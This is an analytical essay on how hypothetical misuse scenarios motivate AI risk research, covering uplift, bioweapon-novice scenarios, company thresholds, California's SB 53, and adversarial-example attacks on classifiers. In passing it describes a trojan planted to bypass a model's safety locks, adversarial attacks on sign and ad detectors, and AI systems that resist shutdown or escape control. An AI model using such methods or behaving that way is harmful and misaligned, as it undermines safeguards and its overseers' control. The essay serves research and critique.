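# Hypothetical misuse scenarios as motivating examples in AI risk research

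## What a misuse scenario is and what it is meant to show

A misuse scenario describes someone deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Such scenarios are common in research on AI risk, often appearing in a paper's first paragraph. In the best known, a person with no scientific training obtains a biological or chemical weapon with a chatbot's help. In others, a scammer sends fraudulent emails in bulk, or a hacker breaks into a power company's computers. Criminals already use AI for fraud, but the weapon scenario, as papers usually describe it, remains hypothetical.

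A scenario becomes a motivating example when an author uses it to show why a research question matters. The practice predates chatbots. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that anyone who studies a type of attack on machine-learning systems for security reasons must supply "at least one sufficiently motivating example". One of theirs is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get the video past a copyright filter. They did not claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems involved and asked readers to treat such examples as sketches, but they thought a security paper should include at least a rough sketch.

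### Why researchers use hypothetical cases

An insurer can estimate the risk of car theft from the base rate, meaning how often cars have been stolen in the past. The worst misuses of AI have few or no precedents, and records from before AI tools existed are a poor guide to what people will do with them.

Researchers also cannot easily test how much AI helps with weapons development. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such a study may break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the results can create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Governments keep much of the relevant data secret.

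Waiting for a real case before acting is dangerous when that case could be a catastrophe. Acting early also has risks, because governments may lock in rules that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Several AI companies faced it in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, and OpenAI described its own step as precautionary because it lacked "definitive evidence". The companies could not have designed these tests without some description of what a novice might do.

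### Some terms

A threat model is an explicit statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what stands in their way. For example, someone pirating a boxing match wants viewers to enjoy it. They may crop the picture or re-film it from a television screen, and they don't care if viewers notice, but they must keep the picture watchable and get past an automatic filter.

Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with AI than without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between "efficacy uplift" (each attack is more likely to succeed), "volume uplift" (the attacker can carry out more attacks) and "target uplift" (the attacker can go after richer and better defended victims). A scammer who used to write ten convincing emails a day and now sends a thousand with AI has gained volume uplift, whether or not any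 single email is more persuasive.

Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds to what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) based their analysis of openly downloadable models on this concept in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A chatbot that only repeats information about a disease from Wikipedia adds no marginal risk. Marginal risk differs from uplift because it also depends on the rest of society, including its defences. A swindler may write far more emails with AI, but if spam filters catch them as well as they caught the old ones, the public is not much worse off.

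Knowledge or tools are dual-use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, software that finds security holes can help an owner fix them or an attacker exploit them.

Tacit knowledge is skill gained by doing, which is hard to pass on in writing. A recipe gives the quantities for a loaf, but a baker knows by touch when the dough is ready. Laboratory work depends on this kind of skill, so Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biosecurity at the University of Cambridge, thinks a list of instructions from a chatbot is unlikely to be enough to produce a usable biological weapon. But she thinks more interactive instruction and laboratory automation could erode this barrier. Bengio and colleagues report that models can already supply some tacit knowledge, such as by helping a user troubleshoot over video.

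### Forecasts, threat models and tests

A motivating example is easy to mistake for three other things.

A misuse scenario differs from a forecast, which attaches a probability to an event and usually a date. Civil servants who write scenarios for planning tend to be careful about this distinction. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which describes five courses that AI might take up to 2030, states that scenarios "are not predictions". Presenting five different futures also makes them hard to mistake for a single forecast. The opening of a research paper usually has room for only one scenario, which is easier to mistake for a forecast.

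In *If and Then*, a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, Nordmann (2007) found that a development introduced as merely possible in an "if" clause tended to become inevitable by the "then" clause. People moved from "if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder" to accusing anyone who doubts the research today of complicity in deaths. A similar argument about misuse might be "if a chatbot could guide a novice to a pathogen, then developers must prepare before the attack comes", where the "then" clause assumes that an attack will happen. Nordmann's criticism applies only in part, because the developments he discussed depended on profound scientific breakthroughs, while chatbots already exist.

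Readers can also mistake an example for a threat model and assume that somebody has worked out the details. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, a "threat profile" has to cover the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and the mechanism that leads to harm. Developers then separately estimate likelihood and impact for each profile. Calling the actor a "novice" supplies very few of these details. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes an attacker by six attributes. One of them, technical sophistication, ranges from people who can only type prompts to people who can alter the model itself, and a safeguard that stops the first group may not stop the second.

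Third, readers may confuse a misuse scenario with a test case, which is a task that a model actually performs and is scored on. For dangerous subjects this is often a proxy task, a harmless task that needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses proxy tasks mainly for reassurance, since a model that does badly at them probably lacks the ability to help with severe harm. A high score is weaker evidence that a model has that ability. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that early tests that need few resources may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests then fail to confirm. A high score on a virology exam therefore doesn't prove that the novice would succeed, because the exam doesn't test the other steps needed to make a weapon.

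### Four questions

People who argue about a scenario are often answering different questions. Kapoor and colleagues found this when they checked seven published analyses of misuse against a six-step framework, which runs from naming the threat, through existing risks and defences, to stating the uncertainties. Six of the seven were incomplete. That did not make them wrong, but on their own they could not show that open models had added to the risk. For reading the opening of a paper, four questions are enough:

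1. Could this happen?
2. Would AI make a difference?
3. How likely is it?
4. Would the proposed research help?

These are separate questions, and a scenario that satisfies the first may not satisfy the others.

Evidence that the event in a scenario could happen can even count against the claim that AI contributes to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, holds that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. If that is right, the event could certainly happen, but how much AI contributes is still open. The answer depends on where the would-be attacker gets stuck. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Better instructions may greatly help someone who has a laboratory and lacks only the instructions, but they don't help someone who cannot obtain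 the materials.

Answers to the second question also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had become better at finding such flaws and that attackers, some linked to states, were using AI in their operations.

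The third question needs its own answer because the same uplift can lead to very different numbers of successful attacks. The expected number in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a tenfold uplift. With five attempts a year, the expected rate rises from one success in 2,000 years to one in 200 years. With 500 attempts a year, it rises from one in 20 years to one in two years. Even a trial that measured the uplift perfectly would not reveal how many attempts to expect. That depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and would try, which Sundaram lists among the open questions. Risk also depends on severity, so even one success in 200 years may be intolerable if it kills millions.

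On the fourth question, a harm can be real, common and plainly worse because of AI while a particular line of research does nothing to reduce it. The clearest case is sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk because open image models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, and victims had already suffered. But many of the models run on an ordinary phone, and copies are widely available. Better safeguards in future models would leave those copies in use, though action against the people and platforms that distribute the images could still help. If a paper on safeguards for future models opened with this example, the answer to the first three questions would be yes, but the answer to the fourth would be doubtful.

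### A sample opening

The following paragraph is invented, but papers on AI risk often begin in much this way:

> Large language models can now answer biology questions that used to require years of training. A person with no scientific background who wanted to cause mass harm could ask a chatbot to guide them through making a dangerous pathogen. We therefore urgently need methods that make models reliably refuse such requests.

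| Question | What the author asserts | What the author implies | What the author leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this happen? | A novice could ask a chatbot for guidance. | The guidance would be correct, and a novice could carry it out. | Materials, equipment, tacit knowledge, and every step after the pathogen exists |
| Would AI make a difference? | Models answer questions that used to require training. | The same person would fail without a chatbot. | Any comparison with search engines, textbooks or a knowledgeable friend |
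| How likely is it? | Nothing | It is likely enough, and near enough, to be urgent. | How many people would try, how often they would succeed, and over what period |
| Would the proposed research help? | The world needs models that refuse reliably. | A refusal would stop this person. | Other models, safeguards outside the model, and the cost to honest biologists who meet refusals |

The second sentence is hard to dispute because of the word "could". Taken literally, it means only that a person might ask a chatbot for help, which anyone with an internet connection can do. Most readers will infer the stronger claim that the person would get the pathogen.

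The first sentence is the one that usually has citations, and good ones exist. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. This strongly supports a claim about what models know, but the same report finds substantial uncertainty about how such knowledge affects the actual risk, given the material obstacles to making a weapon. A citation at the end of the first sentence therefore makes the second seem better supported than it is, and the author then draws a conclusion in the third.

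The paragraph could still be true, and the research could still be a good idea. Researchers could investigate each gap in the table, and the answers might support the author. The main worry is that nobody will investigate, because people may accept a vivid case in place of evidence. Sundaram writes that the AI bioweapon scenario "captures the imagination" and also that it "needs careful unpacking". A reader who can picture the novice at the keyboard may feel that all four questions are settled, when the author has offered evidence on only part of one.

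## The scenarios in papers, company thresholds and laws

Published misuse scenarios range from short stories with named characters to a single sentence quoting a chief executive. Companies and lawmakers have also written versions of these scenarios into rules. This section covers selected texts, so it can show the forms a scenario takes but not how often safety papers use each one. The scenarios can be compared by who the attacker is, whether the author considers what that attacker could do without AI, and whether the author gives a probability.

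### Short stories

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early survey of AI misuse, came out of a 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford. It covers attacks that were already possible or might become plausible within five years, and illustrates them with four short stories.

In one hypothetical scenario, Jackie manages her company's security robot, which its maker guarantees is impossible to hack. An AI system works out from public information what would tempt her, and a human freelancer then writes the attack. Jackie likes model trains, so she clicks on a Facebook advertisement for a train set and opens a brochure that arrives by email. The brochure contains malicious software that steals her password for the robot.

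The second story is about ransomware, software that locks a device until the owner pays. Criminal gangs in eastern Europe use AI to find security holes, then release a program called WannaLaugh. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. Twenty million such payments would total €6 billion. The name recalls WannaCry, a real ransomware outbreak in 2017 that did not involve AI.

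The third story is written as an official report on an assassination. A cleaning robot with a hidden bomb slips in among the robots at a ministry in Berlin. It sweeps corridors and collects litter until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches her and explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, but the buyer paid in cash and they find no further leads.

In the last story, a government misuses AI. Avinash, angry about crime and corruption, posts rants online and buys smoke bombs for a protest. A police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. When he objects, the officer tells him he can't argue with 99.9% accuracy.

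Brundage and colleagues warned before the stories that they were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might not be technically possible within five years. They labelled Jackie's story and the ransomware story "Hypothetical scenario", but gave the assassination story only the heading of an incident report. A reader who saw only that page would have to infer from the content that it was fiction.

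None of the stories gives a probability or describes the same attack without AI. Brundage and colleagues made that comparison in the preceding chapter, where they explained that attackers usually have to choose between crude attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few. A convincing personal email takes skilled work because someone has to research the victim. In Jackie's story AI does that research, so criminals could target thousands of people the same way. The assassination story illustrates a different argument, that people may be more willing to kill when they can stay far away and remain anonymous. A reader who doubts either story can therefore examine the reasoning behind it.

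The authors acknowledged that the evidence available in 2018 was thin. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but they cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected such attacks within 12 months. The respondents were forecasting whether any AI attack would happen, so the survey is not evidence for an outbreak on the scale of WannaLaugh.

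### A real attack with AI added

Other authors start from real events. On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the attack to introduce the risk of bioterrorism in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. They write that the cult had "limited expertise" and still killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. With AI, they argue, "similar groups could achieve far more devastating results", because it could guide them step by step through designing a pathogen, finding materials and spreading the pathogen.

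This scenario has a specific attacker with a known history. The cult carried out the real attack without AI, which provides a baseline for comparison. The paper gives no probability that a similar group will try again or succeed.

The comparison between the real attack and the imagined one is flawed, however, because the attackers both gain AI and switch from a chemical weapon to a biological one. Sarin harms the people who come into contact with it, while a pathogen can spread from person to person, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so much of the extra devastation could come from the change of weapon. To isolate what AI adds, they would have to compare either a sarin attack or a biological attack with and without AI.

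The argument also depends on the assumption that a lack of knowledge held the cult back, rather than a lack of time, equipment or practical skill. "Limited expertise" is the paper's own description, and the paper doesn't explain where the cult's work went wrong. It cites tests in which AI systems without safeguards outperformed virologists, but those tests can't show what the cult was missing.

The next paragraph moves from 13 deaths in Tokyo to the Black Death, which killed roughly half of Europe's population, and then to "mirror bacteria", engineered microbes with reversed molecular structures that might escape the immune system. The authors call mirror bacteria "formidable to create", which makes the bacteria a poor example of what a group with limited expertise could do, even with help.

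Hendrycks had used the same attack two years earlier. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its chapter on malicious use with five men boarding trains, dropping bags of liquid and leaving commuters choking. It counts 5,800 people as "seriously injured", whereas the 2025 paper refers only to more than 5,000 injured. The story mainly serves to show that some people want to kill strangers in large numbers. Aum Shinrikyo's attack does show that, but a single case from 1995 isn't enough to estimate how many such groups exist now.

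### Claims about how many people could attack

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also contains a scenario with no characters or plot, only an argument about numbers. It goes as follows:

1. About 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens.
2. The chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and the access.
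3. With AI assistants, "orders of magnitude more people could have the required skills".
4. The risk therefore rises by orders of magnitude.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two of them would turn 30,000 people into 3 million. The trouble is that the first two steps are about skills and access, while the third is only about skills. Suppose that AI did give 3 million people the skills, but that only one in a hundred of the newcomers could get into a suitable laboratory. About 30,000 newcomers would then be able to act, and the total would double instead of growing a hundredfold. (The one in a hundred is invented.)

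Hendrycks and colleagues' partial answer is that access is getting easier too. They report that the cost of gene synthesis, which produces DNA to order, halves about every 15 months. At that rate, it would fall to 1/256 of its starting level in ten years. Benchtop machines that make DNA could also let buyers avoid suppliers' checks. These trends would raise the risk even if nobody asked a chatbot about biology, so part of the increase belongs in the baseline. They could also make AI's help matter more, since more people would lack only the skills.

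Another weakness of the second step is that the risk is proportional to the number of capable people only if newcomers are as likely to attack, and to succeed, as the original 30,000. The argument understates the risk if trained biologists are less inclined to mass murder than other people, and overstates it if newcomers fail more often.

The attackers in this scenario could be almost anyone. The authors mention Aum Shinrikyo, ISIS and "simply disturbed individuals". Unlike the short stories, the argument starts from an explicit number that other researchers can dispute or improve. The argument doesn't give the probability of an attack today, so a reader who accepts every step learns only about a relative increase.

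### Quoting people in authority

Some papers take their scenario from a prominent figure. Richter (2026) opens *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* with a warning from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that an adversary could use superintelligence to "design a bioweapon". Richter then cites OpenAI's view that AI could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats, and the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues for new evidence that AI might enable biological attacks.

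The first two quotations describe different attackers. Altman's adversary has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, while the person with minimal expertise has the sort of model companies sell today. Richter tests ordinary chatbots, so only the second attacker is relevant to the results. Someone reading the quotations together could easily imagine an unskilled person with a superintelligent assistant, which neither source describes.

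Richter's opening also leaves out a qualification. The original statement, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, says that models might help people with minimal expertise to "recreate" biological threats, which suggests threats that already exist. It adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials "remains a barrier", though not an absolute one. Richter's opening mentions the unskilled attacker but not this barrier. It also gives no probability and no baseline for the risk without AI.

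A quotation from a company leader has some value as evidence. Altman can see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders can't. His company also benefits when people believe its products are powerful, although a warning about weapons is an unusual way to promote them. Readers can't check his judgement from a quotation, so a description of the tests behind it would be much more useful.

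### A questionnaire that requires a scenario

Authors sometimes write a scenario to fill in a form. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a questionnaire called an x-risk sheet, which researchers can attach to their safety papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently limit humanity's potential. In the fourth of the sheet's 15 items, authors have to describe a future scenario in which their line of research could "prevent the sudden, large-scale loss of life". If that doesn't apply, they can describe one in which the research would be highly beneficial.

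Other items are about indirect benefits, likely objections and ways the research might do harm. Authors don't have to identify an attacker or estimate how likely the scenario is.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five existing papers. In three of the scenarios, an AI system exploits a badly chosen goal, ignores basic human values or resists being switched off, without any human attacker. The other two describe misuse.

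The more specific scenario involves Neural Cleanse, a method for finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and later sets off with a secret trigger. In the scenario, adversaries use a trojan to get past the safety locks on a drug design service and then design biological weapons. Neural Cleanse would help because the service's owner could use it to scan the model and find the trojan. The scenario leaves out who planted the trojan, how the attackers would turn a design into a weapon, and why they wouldn't use a model without locks.

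The other misuse scenario is much vaguer. It concerns Outlier Exposure, a way of training software to notice unusual data. Hendrycks and Mazeika suppose that weapons of mass harm become fairly easy to get. They appeal to the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that when many people can each act alone, the least cautious one decides what happens. They conclude that there is a "non-negligible chance" that someone will use the weapons, and that software could flag suspicious behaviour beforehand. But they don't specify the weapon or the behaviour. Software that monitors computer networks needs different data from software that monitors hospital admissions, and a method that works for one might fail for the other.

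A third example comes from researchers who filled in the sheet for their own paper. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, collected 6,707 questions from forecasting tournaments and tested how well language models could answer them. Their whole answer to the sheet's fourth item is that better automated forecasting would help political leaders "avoid precarious moments that could spark a large-scale conflict".

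That sentence barely describes a scenario, because it includes no particular conflict, no attacker and no forecast that changes a leader's mind. It could also apply to research on translation software.

Zou and colleagues were far more specific about what could go wrong. In the last item, on uncertainties, they explain that a leader who sees a 3% forecast may assume the event won't happen, and that leaders may put off a decision while they wait for a better forecast. They add that no tournament can run long enough to show who is good at predicting extremely rare disasters. They had clearly thought about how governments would use their work, and could easily have added a short account of one crisis in which a forecast helped.

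Vague answers have a reasonable defence. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that disasters in complex systems have many causes, and that researchers shouldn't have to connect every paper directly to a disaster. A project may help by making safety features cheaper or by improving the tools operators use to monitor a system. But the sheet has a separate item for indirect benefits, and authors can answer the fourth item without mentioning mass death, so they don't need to invent a catastrophe if they have no convincing one to offer.

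### The novice in company rules

AI companies also use the scenario of a novice misusing a chatbot to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They describe in advance what a dangerous model could do, test whether new models can do it, and add protections to those that can.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a model that reaches the "High" level. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI was still using the framework's levels when it announced that it could not rule out cybersecurity abilities at the top level, "Critical".

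The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them "to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual assistance" is OpenAI's term for uplift.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds in this area, one for existing kinds of weapon and one for new kinds.

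| | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: existing kinds of weapon | Anthropic: new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What they make | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
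| Which steps count | Creating the threat | Creating or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to deployment |
| How much help is enough | "Meaningful" help | "Significantly" helping | Replacing one of a small number of leading specialists, for example hundreds |
| Compared with what | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
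| Probability of an attack | None | None | None |

The novice in these rules is better educated than the one in many papers. A person with no scientific background, like the one in the sample opening, doesn't meet OpenAI's definition or match Anthropic's example. When a company announces that a model might help novices, many readers will picture a member of the public, while the company may mean someone with a chemistry degree. Fewer people have chemistry degrees, but those who do are better able to follow technical instructions.

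OpenAI's threshold also does not specify how many novices the model has to help. The commentary points out that it could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. In a hypothetical population of 10 million people with the right background, that could mean 1,000 potential attackers or 10 million. Two careful testers could therefore disagree about whether the same results met the threshold.

OpenAI compares each new model with a baseline of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, when people relied on search engines and textbooks. A model can therefore reach the threshold without adding any marginal risk, because older chatbots already give the same help. The advantage of a fixed baseline is that it shows when risk has built up gradually. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements might each look harmless.

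Anthropic's first threshold has no explicit baseline, but it covers more of the attack, so a model that helped someone make a weapon but not use it might reach OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's. The policy also recommends that, once models reach this threshold, developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing them. This argument is about a change in probability, but developers don't have to quantify it.

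The threshold for new weapons describes attackers who are far from novices. They have money, trained staff and a serious plan, but lack one of the few experts who could make it work. Anthropic specifies the team's resources, the missing expertise and the scale of the harm, which makes this the closest of the three to a full threat model. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". Researchers rarely get to revise a paper's opening scenario after publication, even when the threat changes.

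For models that can help with existing kinds of weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users, and security measures against theft. These safeguards affect customers, including biologists with good reasons to ask about pathogens. Vague wording can therefore have more direct consequences in a company's threshold than in a paper's introduction.

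### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

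The definition specifies the quality of the help but not who receives it, so a model could qualify by assisting a professor of microbiology as easily as by assisting a novice. It also sets no numerical probability, so people could disagree about what counts as "foreseeable and material."

The law includes a non-AI baseline by excluding risks from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. The exclusion clearly covers a chatbot that repeats a published textbook. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that gathers facts from fifty papers, puts them in order and answers questions about them, because the combined guidance may not be public even if each fact is.

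Companies now have to take account of this definition alongside their own. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets laws in California and Europe. The framework's categories include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic describes its legal compliance in separate documents. In its own policy, "catastrophic risk" refers to dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

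The two meanings differ enormously in scale. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives a toll of 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured for the Tokyo attack. An attack with that toll would easily pass California's casualty threshold, but it would not destabilise the world. An author who cites the law to show that governments take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and then describes a pandemic that kills millions, is using the same phrase for both.

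## Does the scenario fit the research it motivates?

A paper can open with a convincing scenario and then present research that would do nothing about it. Researchers argued about this problem years before chatbots, when much work on machine learning security was about fooling image classifiers, the programs that label pictures. Gilmer and colleagues compared the scenarios in papers on defending these classifiers with the attacks the defences could withstand, and found that the two seldom matched.

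### The small-change rule

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model get something wrong. Interest in them grew after researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a photograph, usually too small for a person to see, could make a good classifier label it as something else. Many others then proposed defences, and most tested them under the same rules. The attacker gets a picture chosen at random and may change it only slightly. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

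maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, written as a list of pixel values, and y is the correct label. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The norm ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. One of the most common norms is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8 means a pixel that starts at 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

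Many papers justified the limit by saying that the attacker must avoid notice, but a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is usually a large change under any of these norms, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. The limit therefore excludes some changes that a stealthy attacker would be willing to make.

### The stop sign

In these papers' most common scenario, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign, and a self-driving car misreads it and crashes.

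Gilmer and colleagues began with the attacker's goal of making cars crash at a junction. That goal doesn't require a subtle change to the road sign. The attacker can put stickers on the sign, scratch it, cover it with a picture of another sign or put a bag over it. A subtle change might last longer before someone repairs it, but an attacker who can't manage one can still make an obvious change.

They then compared the effort of subtly altering a sign with that of knocking it over. A subtle alteration takes expertise and a lot of work, and it may not fool the model in a particular car. It also has to keep working as the light changes and the car approaches. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

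People already steal and vandalise road signs, though rarely to cause a crash. Go! Magazine's *Taking the laughs out of sign vandalism* (2014) reports an average of two deaths a year from stolen or vandalised signs in seven American states that kept records. Many of the culprits wanted a joke or a souvenir.

The designers of a self-driving car must ensure it can cope when it fails to recognise a sign, even without an attack. Signs blow down in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Making the classifier resist tiny changes doesn't help with a missing sign, and many of the proposed defences made classifiers worse at labelling ordinary pictures.

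### Malware and face recognition

The defence papers fit malware detection poorly, although it looks like a better example because real criminals do try to evade detectors. The papers assume an attacker who can make only small changes to a randomly chosen malicious program. Real malware authors write their own programs and can change as much as they like, provided the program still does its job. Some already disguise the code differently in every copy.

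In a face-recognition scenario, an intruder wears patterned glasses so that a camera identifies the intruder as someone with permission to enter. If a guard is also watching, the intruder would do better with a realistic mask that fools both the guard and the camera. If nobody is watching, the intruder doesn't need to look normal.

Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that people couldn't notice. They found no compelling case, although well over fifty papers had used the standard rules.

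### Two tests

Their analysis suggests two tests for any paper that opens with an attacker:

1. Would someone with this goal choose this route over the others available?
2. Would the proposed defence stop the attacker in the scenario?

A scenario can be realistic without fitting the research it motivates. For example, a paper on video filters might describe a pirate who alters a video of a boxing match to avoid detection. Pirates do alter videos, but their changes are large and obvious, so a filter that resists only tiny changes won't stop them.

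Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with a well-regarded defence for a program that reads handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it under the small-change rule. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, leaving the digits readable, the program's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across each picture at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the program and took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

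Even a defence that works can do more harm than good. In one comparison, a defended model did better than an undefended one on attacked photographs but worse on ordinary ones. It was the better choice overall only if at least 7.1% of the photographs were attacked. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that this figure is uncertain, because a cleverer attack could lower either model's score. But it shows why an author can't justify a defence just by showing that an attack is possible.

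Researchers still don't have to wait for a real attack. Gilmer and colleagues wanted them to consider hypothetical future threats, preferably ones based on real-world situations. Researchers who couldn't give a motivating example for the small-change rules could still study them, but should probably present the work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

### The defence of simplified problems

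Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, coined the term "adversarial example" and had helped create the small-change game. He agreed that it did not model real attacks and compared it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient.

Small pixel changes are convenient to study because a computer can score the model's answers without anyone checking the pictures. If a photograph shows a cat, it still shows a cat after each pixel changes slightly. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple solution to this problem would also work on pictures that are harder to score. By 2018 he called the outcome "disappointing". The best defences came from training models directly on this task, and they didn't work outside it.

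There are other arguments for artificial limits. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker with no limits can usually beat any defence, and if every defence scores zero, researchers can't tell which is better. In *Position*, a paper on the state of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A model that fails against small changes can't be safe from an attacker who may make any change, but a model that resists them may still fail against larger ones.

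These are good reasons to study a simplified problem, and a paper that relies on them doesn't need to open with a hypothetical crime. It should instead explain why a solution might carry over to harder problems. Early results from research on small changes to images were discouraging on this point.

A different reply is that an unlikely route may become the easiest one when technology changes. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, answered Gilmer directly with the example of ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising company needs a particular advertisement to get through, so it can't pick an easier picture, and it doesn't want users to notice any change to the advertisement. It can also study the blocker, because the software runs on users' own computers. Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual detectors and fooled them with 100% success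 rates.

At the time, companies had an easier option. Facebook evaded one popular blocker by scrambling the web-page code behind the word "Sponsored". That trick wouldn't work on blockers that examined the finished page as a person sees it, which developers were already building. Altered images would then become the main threat. The paper defends its hypothetical scenario well because it identifies the easier option and explains what would make it stop working.

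### What real attackers do

Later evidence mostly supports Gilmer's view that attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. The gradients in the title show which small changes will increase a model's error the most.

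They also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found techniques that had been known for decades.

The sample included only pages the software was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the software completely. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about this, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

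Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the stop-sign scenario more directly in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried published attacks on four car models sold in the United States, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the cars' cameras. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

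One likely reason is that the cars keep a sign in memory from the moment they detect it until they have passed it, so the attack has to work every time the camera could detect the sign. Suppose an altered sign escapes detection 90% of the time and the car gets 20 independent chances to detect it. The sign would stay hidden on only about 12% of approaches (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). These numbers are invented, but they show how an attack can work well on a single image and badly on the road. Still, the other two combinations worked every time, so some cars are vulnerable.

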